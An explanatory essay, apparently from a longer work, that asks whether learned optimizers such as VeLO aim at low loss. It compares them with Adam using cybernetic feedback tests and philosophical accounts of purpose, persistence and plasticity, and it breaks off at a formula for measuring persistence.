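# Testing whether a learned update rule aims at low loss, with Adam as the comparison

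## Update rules, learned and hand-designed

A learned update rule, also called a learned optimizer, is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. It takes in signals about a model during training and outputs changes to that model's parameters. For most of the history of deep learning, people have written update rules by hand. The best known of these is Adam, from Kingma and Ba's paper *Adam* (2014). Researchers train a learned rule by scoring how well it trains other models and adjusting it to improve that score.

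A learned update rule is trained to reduce loss, so it is easy to describe the finished network as trying to reduce loss. Since the 1940s, cyberneticists and philosophers have proposed tests for when such a description is justified for a system that is not a person. Most of the tests rely on something measurable, such as error correction or recovery after a disturbance. Learned update rules suit these tests well because a researcher knows every input, can rerun the system thousands of times and can record its behaviour as numbers. Adam is a useful comparison because nobody trained it. If Adam also passes a test, passing that test cannot show that training gave the learned rule a goal.

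### Loss, gradient and step size

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the model does its task, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. The gradient gives the direction of parameter change in which the loss rises fastest, and how steeply it rises. An update rule is the procedure that turns gradients, and sometimes other signals, into parameter changes.

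The simplest case has one parameter x and a loss in the shape of a parabola:

f(x) = ½hx²

The positive number h is the curvature, and a larger h means steeper sides. The loss is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else, and its gradient at x is hx. Gradient descent, the oldest update rule, subtracts the gradient times a fixed step size α (also called the learning rate):

new x = x − αhx = (1 − αh)x

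So each step multiplies x by the same number, 1 − αh, and multiplies the loss by the square of that number. If the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks towards zero. That holds exactly when αh lies between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step lands further from the minimum than the last one did. From a start at x = 10:

| αh | Multiplier | x after steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9, 8.1, 7.29 |
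| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −10, 10, −10 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

In the last row, with h = 1, the loss rises from 50 to 112.5 to about 253. Gradient descent performs the same subtraction there as in the first row and never compares the new loss with the old one.

Real models have millions of parameters, and the curvature differs from one direction to another. Suppose it is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. The steep direction requires α to be below 0.002, and at α = 0.001 the distance in the flat direction shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so halving it takes about 690 steps. Much of optimizer design aims to avoid this slow progress in flat directions.

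### Momentum and Adam

One remedy is momentum. The rule keeps a running total of past gradients, the velocity u, lets old contributions fade by a factor β at each step, and moves by the velocity instead of the latest gradient:

uₜ = βuₜ₋₁ + gₜ
xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − αuₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t. When gradients keep pointing the same way, the velocity builds up, and with β = 0.9 it approaches ten times the gradient. When gradients alternate in sign, they largely cancel. Momentum can also overshoot the minimum. On the parabola with h = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, starting at x = 10 with no velocity, momentum carries x to 9, 7.2, 4.86, 2.27 and then −0.29. The stored velocity keeps pushing x to about −6.0 at step nine before it turns back, and the loss climbs from nearly zero to about 18. The run eventually settles at zero, so a rule can reach the minimum even if it raises the loss for several steps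 first.

Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, which works much like momentum, and adds a second running average, of the squared gradient. For each parameter, Kingma and Ba's formulas are:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so they would be too small in the early steps without the corrections in the third and fourth lines. (In β₁ᵗ and β₂ᵗ, t is a power.) The default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The ε term mainly prevents division by zero.

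The division makes the size of Adam's first step nearly independent of the gradient's size. At t = 1 the average m₁ is 0.1g, and the correction divides it by 0.1, which gives back g. The average v₁ is 0.001g², and its corrected value is g². The step is therefore α · g / (|g| + ε), which has size α and the sign of g unless the gradient is so tiny that ε matters. At x = 10, the gradient is 10 with h = 1 and 50,000 with h = 5,000, and Adam moves x to 9.999 in both cases. Gradient descent with the same α has αh = 5 in the second case and moves x to −40.

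Later steps follow the same pattern. Multiplying every gradient by a constant c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so the constant cancels. Kingma and Ba show that steps stay approximately within α. With the default settings, the strict ceiling is about 3.2α, and Adam reaches it only if a parameter's gradient has been zero at every earlier step. When recent gradients differ in sign, as they tend to near a minimum, m̂ is small compared with √v̂ and the steps get shorter, which Kingma and Ba call a form of automatic annealing. The bound also makes Adam slow on some problems. With steps of at most about 0.001, it needs about ten thousand steps to move a parameter from 10 to 0.

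The loss value does not appear in these formulas. Adam receives gradients and a step count, so the same gradients would produce the same updates whether the loss was 5 or 5,000.

### Putting a network in place of the formula

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, write optimizers in a form that covers the hand-designed and the learned alike. An optimizer has a state s, which stores information about the run so far; a transition F, which updates the state from the latest gradient; and a readout w, which turns the state into a parameter change:

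sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, gₜ)
xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + w · sₜ

For momentum, the state is the velocity, a single number. The transition is βs + g, and the readout is −α. Adam also fits if the state includes its averages and step counter and F includes the division. In a learned update rule, F is a neural network and the state has many numbers, but nobody specifies what they stand for. Training finds the weights of F and w.

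Modern work on learned update rules begins with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016). Their F was a recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. They applied a copy of it to each parameter of the model being trained. The copies shared weights but kept separate states, so a very small network could train models with tens of thousands of parameters. Like Adam, it took only the gradient as input.

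The outer process that finds the weights is meta-training. It runs as a loop around ordinary training:

1. Draw a task at random, for instance a small image classifier with fresh random parameters.
2. Let the current update rule train that model for a fixed number of steps, and record the loss along the way.
3. Reduce the record to one score, the meta-objective. Andrychowicz and colleagues added up the losses at all steps. Others take only the loss at the end.
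4. Estimate how the score would change if the weights of the update rule were slightly different.
5. Shift those weights a little in the direction that improves the score, and start again with another task.

After many rounds, the researchers freeze the rule's weights. The rule then trains new models without changing, apart from the state it carries through each run. Andrychowicz and colleagues used Adam to make the weight changes in step 5, so Adam, the comparison case in all the tests to come, also helped produce one of the original learned rules.

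Suppose an update rule has a single trainable number φ and moves x by −φ times the gradient. It is meta-trained on two parabolas, h = 1 and h = 3, both starting at x = 1, and scored by the loss after one step. The summed score is ½(1 − φ)² + (3/2)(1 − 3φ)², which is lowest at φ = 10/28, or about 0.357. This rule lowers the loss quickly on both tasks. On a parabola with h = 6, which meta-training never included, φh is about 2.14, so each step multiplies x by about −1.14 and the loss grows without limit. Meta-training selected only for low loss, but the resulting rule contains only the number 0.357. A network with thousands of weights could contain much more. Finding out whether it does requires experiments, because the scoring procedure alone cannot settle it.

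The early experiments show the same pattern of success and failure on a larger scale. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained their network to run for 100 steps on a tiny handwritten-digit classifier with 20 hidden units. The learned rule beat Adam and three other standard rules, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the run was extended to 200 steps, and when the classifier had 40 hidden units or a second layer. It stopped working when they replaced the classifier's smooth sigmoid units with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), a follow-up from the next year, adds that the loss under the learned rule increases dramatically over much longer runs.

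The gradient-only subject in the tests is a network of this type, built and analyzed by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They meta-trained separate networks on four kinds of problem: random linear regressions, the Rosenbrock function (a curved valley in two parameters), a toy classifier with 8,577 parameters and a digit classifier with 82,250. The meta-objective was the average training loss over the run. Each network beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam on that score, even though the researchers chose the settings for each of those rules from 2,500 random candidates per problem. On linear regression, however, momentum reached a lower loss late in the run. Losses are largest early on and contribute most to the average then, so a rule can have a better average and still finish with a higher loss. The researchers also found recognizable mechanisms inside the networks, including momentum.

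### VeLO

The second subject, VeLO (versatile learned optimizer), is far larger and receives much more information. In this Google project, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) set out to produce one learned optimizer for deep learning in general, with no settings to tune.

VeLO has two levels. Models store their parameters in arrays called tensors, roughly one or two per layer. For each tensor, VeLO runs a recurrent network with 512 units, which produces the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. The tiny network then computes the change to each parameter in the tensor. This saves compute because the larger network runs only once per tensor, while the tiny one runs millions of times.

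VeLO's inputs fall into three groups. The first is gradient statistics like Adam's, consisting of averages of the gradient over three timescales and averages of its square. The second is the training loss. VeLO keeps moving averages of the loss over ten timescales, along with their running minimums, and converts them into features that are near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is diverging. The third is the fraction of training already completed, which VeLO can compute only because the user states at the outset how many steps the run will have. The stated number of steps affects VeLO's behaviour a good deal. The loss input matters for any test of goals because it gives VeLO a signal when the loss goes up, whereas Adam and the gradient-only network can respond only to the gradients.

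VeLO's meta-objective was only the training loss at the last step. Metz and colleagues report that this led to lower final losses than using the average loss would have, but warn that the loss may level off in the middle of a run or, in extreme cases, even rise for a while. The candidate goal for VeLO is therefore a low loss at the end of the run, while for the gradient-only network it is a low average loss over the run. A test that treats every rise in the loss as a failure would misjudge VeLO.

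The team used evolution strategies to estimate how the final loss depended on VeLO's weights. This method makes small random changes to the weights, trains models to completion with each changed version, and shifts the weights towards the changes that gave a lower final loss. The tasks included training image classifiers, image generators, language models and other learned optimizers. Training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

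On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, Metz and colleagues counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half of them, and over sixteen times as many on more than 14 percent. However, the tasks resembled those used in meta-training, and the comparison counts steps rather than hours, although a step of VeLO takes more computation than a step of Adam. The same paper also lists failures in settings less like those of meta-training. VeLO fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs beyond 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning task, in which a simulated four-legged creature must learn to walk, one of the two training methods left the creature standing still.

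VeLO did badly in an independent test a year later. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared it with hand-designed optimizers, all at default settings, on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: image classification, reconstruction of medical scans, prediction of clicks on advertisements and a task on molecular graphs. On the benchmark's score for training speed, where 1 means fastest on every workload, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19 when speed was measured in time, and 1.00 and 0.00 when it was measured in steps. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecular graphs. Surprisingly, this was the only one of six MLCommons workloads on which Metz and colleagues had found VeLO worse than Adam. On image classification, VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047).

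VeLO did better on held-out data, with a wall-clock speed score of 0.71 against 0.49 for the best rival. Rezk and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting. On several workloads, lowering the training loss further worsens results on new data, so a rule that lowers it less does better. The held-out result counts in VeLO's favour in practice, but it is poor evidence that VeLO aims at low training loss, the quantity its meta-training scored. Four workloads are not many, and they do not refute the results on the 83 tasks, but they do show that the large speedups failed to carry over to problems people had not built to resemble VeLO's own.

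### Learned optimizers in 2026

Since then, researchers have tried to reduce the compute needed for meta-training and to find rules that work on larger models. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe two earlier steps. μLO reduced the compute needed for meta-training, and their own Celo needed only 24 GPU-hours but did not carry over to large-scale tasks. Celo2 needs 4.5 GPU-hours. They meta-trained it on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training. On that model it beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW (Adam plus a small, steady shrinking of the parameters). Celo2 learns less of the update by design, since it rescales its network's output to a standard size and leaves the step size to the user. On the parabola, the step size determines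 whether a rule descends or diverges, so some of Celo2's stability comes from the user's tuning.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, addressed the failures late in long runs. Their meta-training often restarts from the point where an earlier run had reached its lowest loss, just before training tended to fail. It first scores the learned rule on how closely it copies the updates of a hand-designed expert, then gradually shifts to scoring it on the loss. Adam was the best expert for the simpler of their two architectures. Their strongest rule beat AdamW on every task they tried. It also beat Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still ahead at 1.3 billion. The imitation phase complicates the comparison with Adam, because a rule trained this way may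 have copied some of its behaviour from Adam.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a rule with 37,389 parameters, meta-trained on four networks of under 10,000 parameters each and then tested on language, vision and graph models. The baselines are Adam and gradient descent at default settings, which makes the comparison a fair test of convenience, but tuned baselines would be harder to beat.

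Hand-designed rules still dominate in practice, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AdamW as the unchallenged default for nearly a decade and Muon as its first serious challenger, and lists the developers of the GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 language models among those who have switched to Muon. The rule that displaces Adam may well be hand-designed too.

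None of these benchmark results shows whether a learned update rule aims at low loss, or whether Adam does. A rule can lower the loss very fast without aiming at anything, or it could aim at low loss and be bad at reaching it.

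## The feedback test: is the rule steered by its remaining error?

The earliest test grew out of anti-aircraft work in the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs alone. This suits update rules, whose inputs and outputs are numbers that a researcher can save.

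They first classify behaviour as active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, or passive if the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown object or a soaring bird. This distinction is of little use for software, because the computer powers the update whatever the gradients are. Gradient descent, Adam and VeLO therefore all count as active.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself.

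Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. The torpedo uses it, because signals from the target keep changing its course, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the snake example. They probably mean that the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike, if not during it.

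Some behaviour with feedback is also predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba follows the source it reacts to.

### Drawing the boundary

Feedback runs in a loop, so anyone testing for it must first decide which parts of the loop belong to the system. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, uses the toilet tank as an example. When the water drops, the float drops and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. No single part regulates the water level. In training, the update rule is one part of the loop. It turns the gradient into an update, which changes the parameters, and the model and data then determine the next gradient from those parameters.

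If the boundary goes around the rule alone, gradient descent is just multiplication by −α and does not refer to a loss. If someone flips the sign of every gradient before the rule receives it, each step on the parabola multiplies x by 1 + αh instead of 1 − αh. With αh = 0.1, x moves from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, so the same rule now increases the loss. Adam and the gradient-only network cannot distinguish flipped gradients from ordinary ones either. VeLO also receives the loss, so it would get flipped gradients together with a rising loss, and an experiment could show whether its updates change as a result.

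A wider boundary that includes the rule, the model, the data and the gradient computation contains the whole feedback loop. It now makes sense to ask whether the system is directed at low loss, but much of that direction comes from the gradient computation, which every optimizer shares. A pass at this boundary applies to the training run as a whole, so to credit the learned rule with any of the direction, a researcher has to replace it with Adam, keep the rest of the loop fixed and look for a difference.

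### Cutting the loop

Once the boundary and the candidate goal are fixed, there is a simple way to find out whether feedback matters:

1. Run the optimizer normally and save every gradient.
2. Move the starting point in a direction in which the loss changes.
3. Run from the new start with live gradients, computed at each step as usual.
4. Run from the new start again, with a fresh internal state, but feed the rule the saved gradients.
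5. Compare where the two runs end with the candidate goal.

If the saved gradients work just as well as live ones, the rule did not need feedback to reach the goal. Take gradient descent with α = 0.1 and h = 1, a candidate goal of x = 0, and a start moved from 1 to 1.5:

| Step | Start 1, live | Start 1.5, live | Start 1.5, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
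| 10 | 0.349 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.505 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The updates in the original run add up to −1, so replaying them moves x from 1.5 to 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.125. With live gradients, the extra distance shrinks by a tenth at every step. Although x never reaches 0, this does not count against the rule. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, theories in this tradition only require a system to keep getting closer to its goal or to oscillate around it.

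A useful control is a script that subtracts 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081 and so on, whatever the current value. From a start of 1 it ends at 0, exactly like gradient descent, but from 1.5 it ends at 0.5. Like the striking snake, the script was aimed once and nothing corrects it afterwards.

Adam also fails to return when the gradients are replayed, as does any other rule that uses only gradients. The same gradients give the same updates, so the replayed run is a copy of the original shifted by 0.5, and a researcher can predict its result without running it. The live run's result can't be predicted this way, and a rule passes if live gradients bring it back. On this parabola Adam does return to near 0, but more slowly.

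AdamW is an exception because it also shrinks the parameters at every step. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it removes one part in 100,000 of the displacement per step even when the gradients are replayed, which halves the displacement in about 69,000 steps. After a long enough run, the rule would seem to have removed the displacement without feedback, so the researcher should switch the decay off before the test.

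VeLO has at least two feedback loops to cut, since both the gradients and the losses depend on the current parameters. A researcher can replay the gradients while keeping the losses live, or the reverse. The first test is more interesting because, if live losses alone changed VeLO's updates in a way that lowered the final loss, VeLO would be correcting errors using an input that Adam lacks.

In real models, random data order makes two runs differ even from the same start, so repeated runs are needed to separate the effect of the replay from noise. The result also depends on the direction of the displacement. Along a direction with curvature of only 0.001, a leftover displacement of 0.5 adds only 0.000125 to the loss, so the replayed run would look like a success.

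### Is a gradient a margin of error?

Returning under live gradients does not quite satisfy the 1943 definition of feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues require that the "margin of error" control the behaviour, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state that the observer takes as its purpose. A gradient gives the slope, not this distance. On the parabola the slope is hx, so it equals 1 at distance 1 when h = 1 and at distance 10 when h = 0.1. The losses at these points are 0.5 and 5, but gradient descent with α = 0.1 moves by 0.1 in both cases.

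A rule can use the real margin. The Polyak step size, a hand-designed method, sets α to the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, divided by the squared slope. With h = 1 this moves x from 1 to 0.5, and with h = 0.1 it moves x from 10 to 5. The slope is 1 both times, but the second step is ten times as long, and each step halves the distance to the minimum. However, somebody has to supply the lowest possible loss, which people seldom know for a real model.

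Adam discards even more of the gradient's size than gradient descent does. Adam's first step is 0.001 in both cases. Its later steps depend on how the current slope compares with earlier slopes. This comparison carries some information about the distance to the minimum, because on any one parabola the slope halves whenever the distance halves. Adam's steps therefore roughly reflect the fraction of the distance that remains, but not the distance itself.

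Rosenblueth and colleagues are less strict in their own examples. They say a bloodhound judges distance by the intensity of a scent, although a faint source nearby and a strong one far away can produce the same intensity. A gradient is a similar proxy, since its direction is a good local guide but its size is a poor measure of distance. If scent is good enough to count as feedback for the bloodhound, so is the gradient for an update rule, and gradient descent and Adam both use negative feedback.

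Even so, this feedback pushes the slope to zero rather than the loss. If a loss has two valleys, with floors at 5 and 0, the slope is zero on both floors. Once a gradient-only rule has settled in the higher valley, it receives the same inputs as it would in the lower one, and those inputs contain no remaining error to correct.

VeLO receives the loss but not the lowest reachable loss, which would have to be subtracted to get the remaining error. Consider a classifier that guesses the outcome of fair coin flips, with new flips at every step. On the usual loss for two-way classification, no model can average below about 0.693, so a loss of 0.70 is nearly perfect. On a task with learnable answers, the same loss is worse than blind guessing.

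VeLO's loss features mostly describe the trend, and a flat trend can mean that the run has reached the floor or that it has stalled far above it. The running minimums allow a comparison with the best loss so far, but while a run is still improving, the current loss is the best so far, so the comparison doesn't show how much further it could fall. Meta-training on many tasks may have given VeLO a way to estimate how far losses usually fall, but having the loss as an input does not show that it makes such an estimate. The loss input does clearly give VeLO a direct signal that the loss has risen.

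### Overshoot as undamped feedback

Feedback can also increase the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots the light, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again and swings more and more widely, missing the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. The hand shakes more and more on the way to the mouth until the water spills.

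Gradient descent does the same when αh is above 2. With α = 0.1 and h = 25, it takes x from 1 to −1.5, then to 2.25, then to −3.375. Every update points towards the minimum but is too large. The cause is slightly different in the machine, which keeps turning for too long. Momentum is closer to the machine because its stored velocity carries x past the minimum.

The 1943 paper supports both answers to whether the diverging run still has low loss as its goal. It says that the swinging machine misses its goal and that the patient's purpose goes unfulfilled, which implies that there was a goal to miss. But it also equates goal-directed behaviour with control by negative feedback, and says that undamped feedback becomes positive, which implies that the run has no such goal. The loop-cutting test favours the second answer. When the start is again moved from 1 to 1.5, the displacement grows from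 0.5 to 0.75 to 1.125 with live gradients but stays at 0.5 with replayed gradients, so the loop is working but amplifies errors.

The test result also depends on the loss surface. With α = 0.1, the same rule corrects errors on any parabola with a curvature below 20 and amplifies them when the curvature is above 20. Adam does not diverge in this way at h = 25, because its steps stay small. So Adam, which was designed by hand, passes here, whereas the one-number rule from the earlier example, which was meta-trained for low loss, diverges at h = 6.

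A rising loss can come from drift as well as from undamped feedback. A learned network may output a small constant update even when the gradient is zero, and over a long run this could carry the parameters away from the minimum. The updates keep changing sign in an oscillation but mostly keep the same sign in a drift. Either could in principle explain the sharp rise in loss over long runs in *Learning Gradient Descent*, and the loss curve alone is not enough to tell which.

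### Does momentum predict, and what runs like a clock?

The cat in the 1943 paper predicts by extrapolating the path of the mouse. Momentum also uses past gradients to set the next step, but an ordinary minimum doesn't move. Testing whether momentum predicts as the cat does requires a moving minimum.

Suppose the minimum moves by 0.01 per step in a constant direction, with h = 1 and α = 0.1. Gradient descent ends up trailing it by 0.1, and momentum with β = 0.9 by 0.01. Gradient descent with α = 1 also trails by 0.01 without any memory, so momentum here acts like a larger step size. Momentum follows the minimum at a constant distance instead of heading for where the minimum will be. Raising β to 1 would remove the lag in principle, but then nothing would damp the oscillations. Adam at its default settings cannot keep up, because its steps never exceed about 0.003.

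By this standard, momentum is closer to the amoeba than to the cat. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, comes closer to prediction because it computes the gradient at the point where the stored velocity is about to carry the parameters. Starting from x = 10, with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and a fixed minimum, it overshoots to about −3.5, while ordinary momentum reaches −6.0. Rosenblueth and colleagues count throwing a stone at a moving target as second-order prediction because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Nesterov momentum extrapolates only the optimizer's own path, which corresponds to the path of the stone.

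They also say that prediction needs information about time as well as space, and a structure that can interpret it. VeLO receives suitable inputs, namely the fraction of training completed and the trend of the loss, but that doesn't show that it uses them to forecast anything.

The fraction completed is also VeLO's most clock-like part, because it goes from 0 to 1 whatever happens to the loss. Unlike the clock in the 1943 paper, it has a final reading, but it gets there by counting rather than by correcting an error. Adam contains a clock too. On every task, its correction for starting the averages at zero multiplies the gradient average by 10 at step one, by about 1.5 at step ten and by almost exactly 1 at step fifty. Learning-rate schedules that run without gradient input are also clocks.

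Behaviour that runs regardless of the error can be harder to spot in a learned network, because the network's state may change by itself. One test is to feed the rule zero gradients and record its updates. Ordinary momentum with β = 0.9 moves a further nine times its last step in total as its updates decay to zero. If a network that sees only gradients keeps producing updates on zeros, that part of its behaviour cannot be a response to the loss or its slope.

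### Can any outcome count as a goal?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definition covered nearly everything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that even a motionless object shows "behavior" if the things around it move. An update rule that outputs zero at every step while the data change would also show "behavior".

Taylor's main complaint, as Ponce (1978) sets out in *La definición de sistemas teleológicos*, was that an object always stands in some definite relation to other things in time and space, and the definition gives no way to choose one of these relations as the goal. Gradient descent started at x = 1 reaches x = 0.349 after ten steps, and nothing in the 1943 wording prevents an observer from calling "0.349 at step ten" the goal. The observer could equally call −3.375 at step three the goal of the diverging run. Taylor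 also disputed the examples, arguing that people can fire a guided missile at random, just like a gun, and that a loaded roulette wheel is not random.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Ponce describes their main example, a dog track where a mechanical greyhound runs among live ones. When the hare changes course, all the greyhounds do too, including the mechanical one, but the hare does not respond to them. An account of the greyhounds that left out the hare would miss the essential thing. Rosenblueth and Wiener now said that purposeful behaviour requires the object to register signals from its surroundings, be guided by the goal and have a flexible course, which excludes a stopped clock and a falling stone. They added that purpose applies to whole sequences of behaviour and has no meaning for a single instant.

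This works well against the arbitrary goals. If gradient descent starts at 1.5 instead of 1, x is 0.523 after ten steps, so the goal of 0.349 at step ten only described where the first run happened to be. The candidate x = 0 is not ruled out. The point about sequences also makes sense for optimizers, since one subtraction looks the same in a run that converges and in one that diverges. They also held that an object is more purposeful the less energy it takes to change its behaviour. Ponce objects that this leaves no clear line between purposeful and purposeless cases. The condition cannot rank optimizers either, because a large gradient takes no more energy to deliver than a small one.

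Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that the origin of the behaviour should not matter. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage in which they imagine a car chasing a man down a road and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human or a mechanism is steering. On this view, if Adam and a learned rule behave alike, they are equally purposeful, and meta-training is irrelevant. According to Ponce, Taylor objected that the same observable behaviour is compatible with very different purposes, and that a machine can act exactly like a living thing without being one. The reply also does not deal with every simple system that returns to rest, such as a marble in a bowl.

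### Missing goals and rival goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in 1959. One is that the goal object may not exist. When a cat waits at an empty mousehole, there is no mouse to send it a signal or stand in any relation to it.

Optimizers sometimes have no minimum to reach. The loss e⁻ˣ, for example, keeps falling as x increases. Some classifiers behave the same way, because they can always lower the loss by becoming more confident in correct answers. On e⁻ˣ, gradient descent from x = 0 with α = 0.1 reaches about 4.6 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after 10,000, with losses of roughly 0.01 and 0.001. It works without a minimum because it needs only the slope at its current position. This answers Scheffler's worry for optimizers, but it weakens the 1943 account, which refers to signals from the goal, because the gradient comes from the optimizer's position whether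 or not a goal exists.

Rival goals are harder to deal with. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports Scheffler's version of the problem. If no mouse appears, a cat's crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. Scheffler argued that we can't settle which goal it has by saying the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream.

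A run on the parabola that ends at x = 0 also fits three goals, because the loss is lowest there, the slope is zero and the parameter is as small as it can be. If the minimum is moved to x = 3 and the run ends there, a small parameter is not the goal. The loss cos x separates low loss from zero slope, because it has a peak at 0 and a valley at about 3.14, and the slope is zero at both. Gradient descent and Adam stay on the peak if they start exactly there, which does not fit the goal of low loss. If gradient descent starts at 0.001, it moves away from the peak and into the valley, which would be odd if the goal were any point of zero slope. Both results fit the goal of moving downhill from the current point.

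Learned rules have more possible aims to tell apart. A run in which the loss falls smoothly is equally consistent with aiming at a low average loss and aiming at a low final loss. Only a run in which these aims conflict can distinguish them, such as one where a temporary rise in loss leads to a lower loss at the end. Someone who knew only VeLO's results in the comparison by Rezk and colleagues might conclude that it has yet another aim, low loss on held-out data.

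It is much easier to test what an optimizer would have done in a different situation than what Scheffler's cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, because a researcher can build the relevant loss surface and rerun the optimizer on it. But Tugby describes difficulties that more runs do not remove. One comes from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, who imagined a bird of prey that always wounds its prey and never kills it. Its behaviour suggests that its goal is to wound. Likewise, if a learned rule always stalls at a loss of 0.1 when 0 is reachable, its behaviour fits a goal of 0.1 better than a goal of 0.

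The other difficulty is that failures can be excused as the result of obstacles. If an obstacle is anything that stops a system from reaching its goal, then any system would reach any goal if no obstacle got in the way. Someone convinced that VeLO aims at low loss could blame obstacles for its failures on very large models and very long runs, and for any new failure. To prevent this, a researcher has to write down the tasks, model sizes and run lengths before the test begins, and count every failure within that range against the candidate goal.

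## The persistence and plasticity tests: disturbing the rule and varying its start

Writing the tasks down in advance stops people from excusing failures, but a researcher still has to choose what to change between runs. Philosophers of biology in the 1940s and 1950s proposed two signs of goal-directedness. Persistence is continuing towards a goal, or returning to it, after a disturbance. Plasticity is reaching the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024) that a researcher can often look for both while knowing little about how a system works inside, by putting it in different situations and watching whether its behaviour changes in a way that still leads to the supposed goal.

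### What Braithwaite and Nagel meant

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, writing in 1953, used slightly different words. According to Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, they were plasticity and "variancy". A rat shows plasticity when it tries another route to food after someone blocks its usual one. A homing torpedo shows variancy when, within limits, it finds its target whatever the weather, sea conditions or the target's evasive action.

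Ernest Nagel defined the terms differently from Braithwaite, and most later writers follow him. His plasticity covers both alternative routes and different starting positions, so it includes much of what Braithwaite called variancy. His persistence means correction along the way. Tugby sets out Nagel's formal version from 1961. A system is in its goal state, and one of its parts changes in a way that would push the system out of that state if every other part stayed the same. Nagel called this change a primary variation. The system is "directively organized" if its other parts then change so that it keeps the goal state or moves back toward it.

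In his article on goal-directedness, Tugby describes a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensating changes. The replay experiment from the feedback test can check whether a change fits this description. Moving the start from 1 to 1.5 was a disturbance, because the old updates no longer led to 0. Some popular ways of testing optimizers are not disturbances in this sense.

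Nagel and Braithwaite treat persistence and plasticity as matters of degree. A system has more of them the wider the range of changes it can cope with, and almost any system that settles into a stable state has some. Bedau observes that a marble in a bowl passes both tests, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back when someone nudges it. Nagel added a condition about independent variables to exclude such cases. Tugby wonders whether we should instead accept that the marble is goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile.

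### Measuring the two features

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both features into numbers. Their persistence score compares moves towards the goal with what chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

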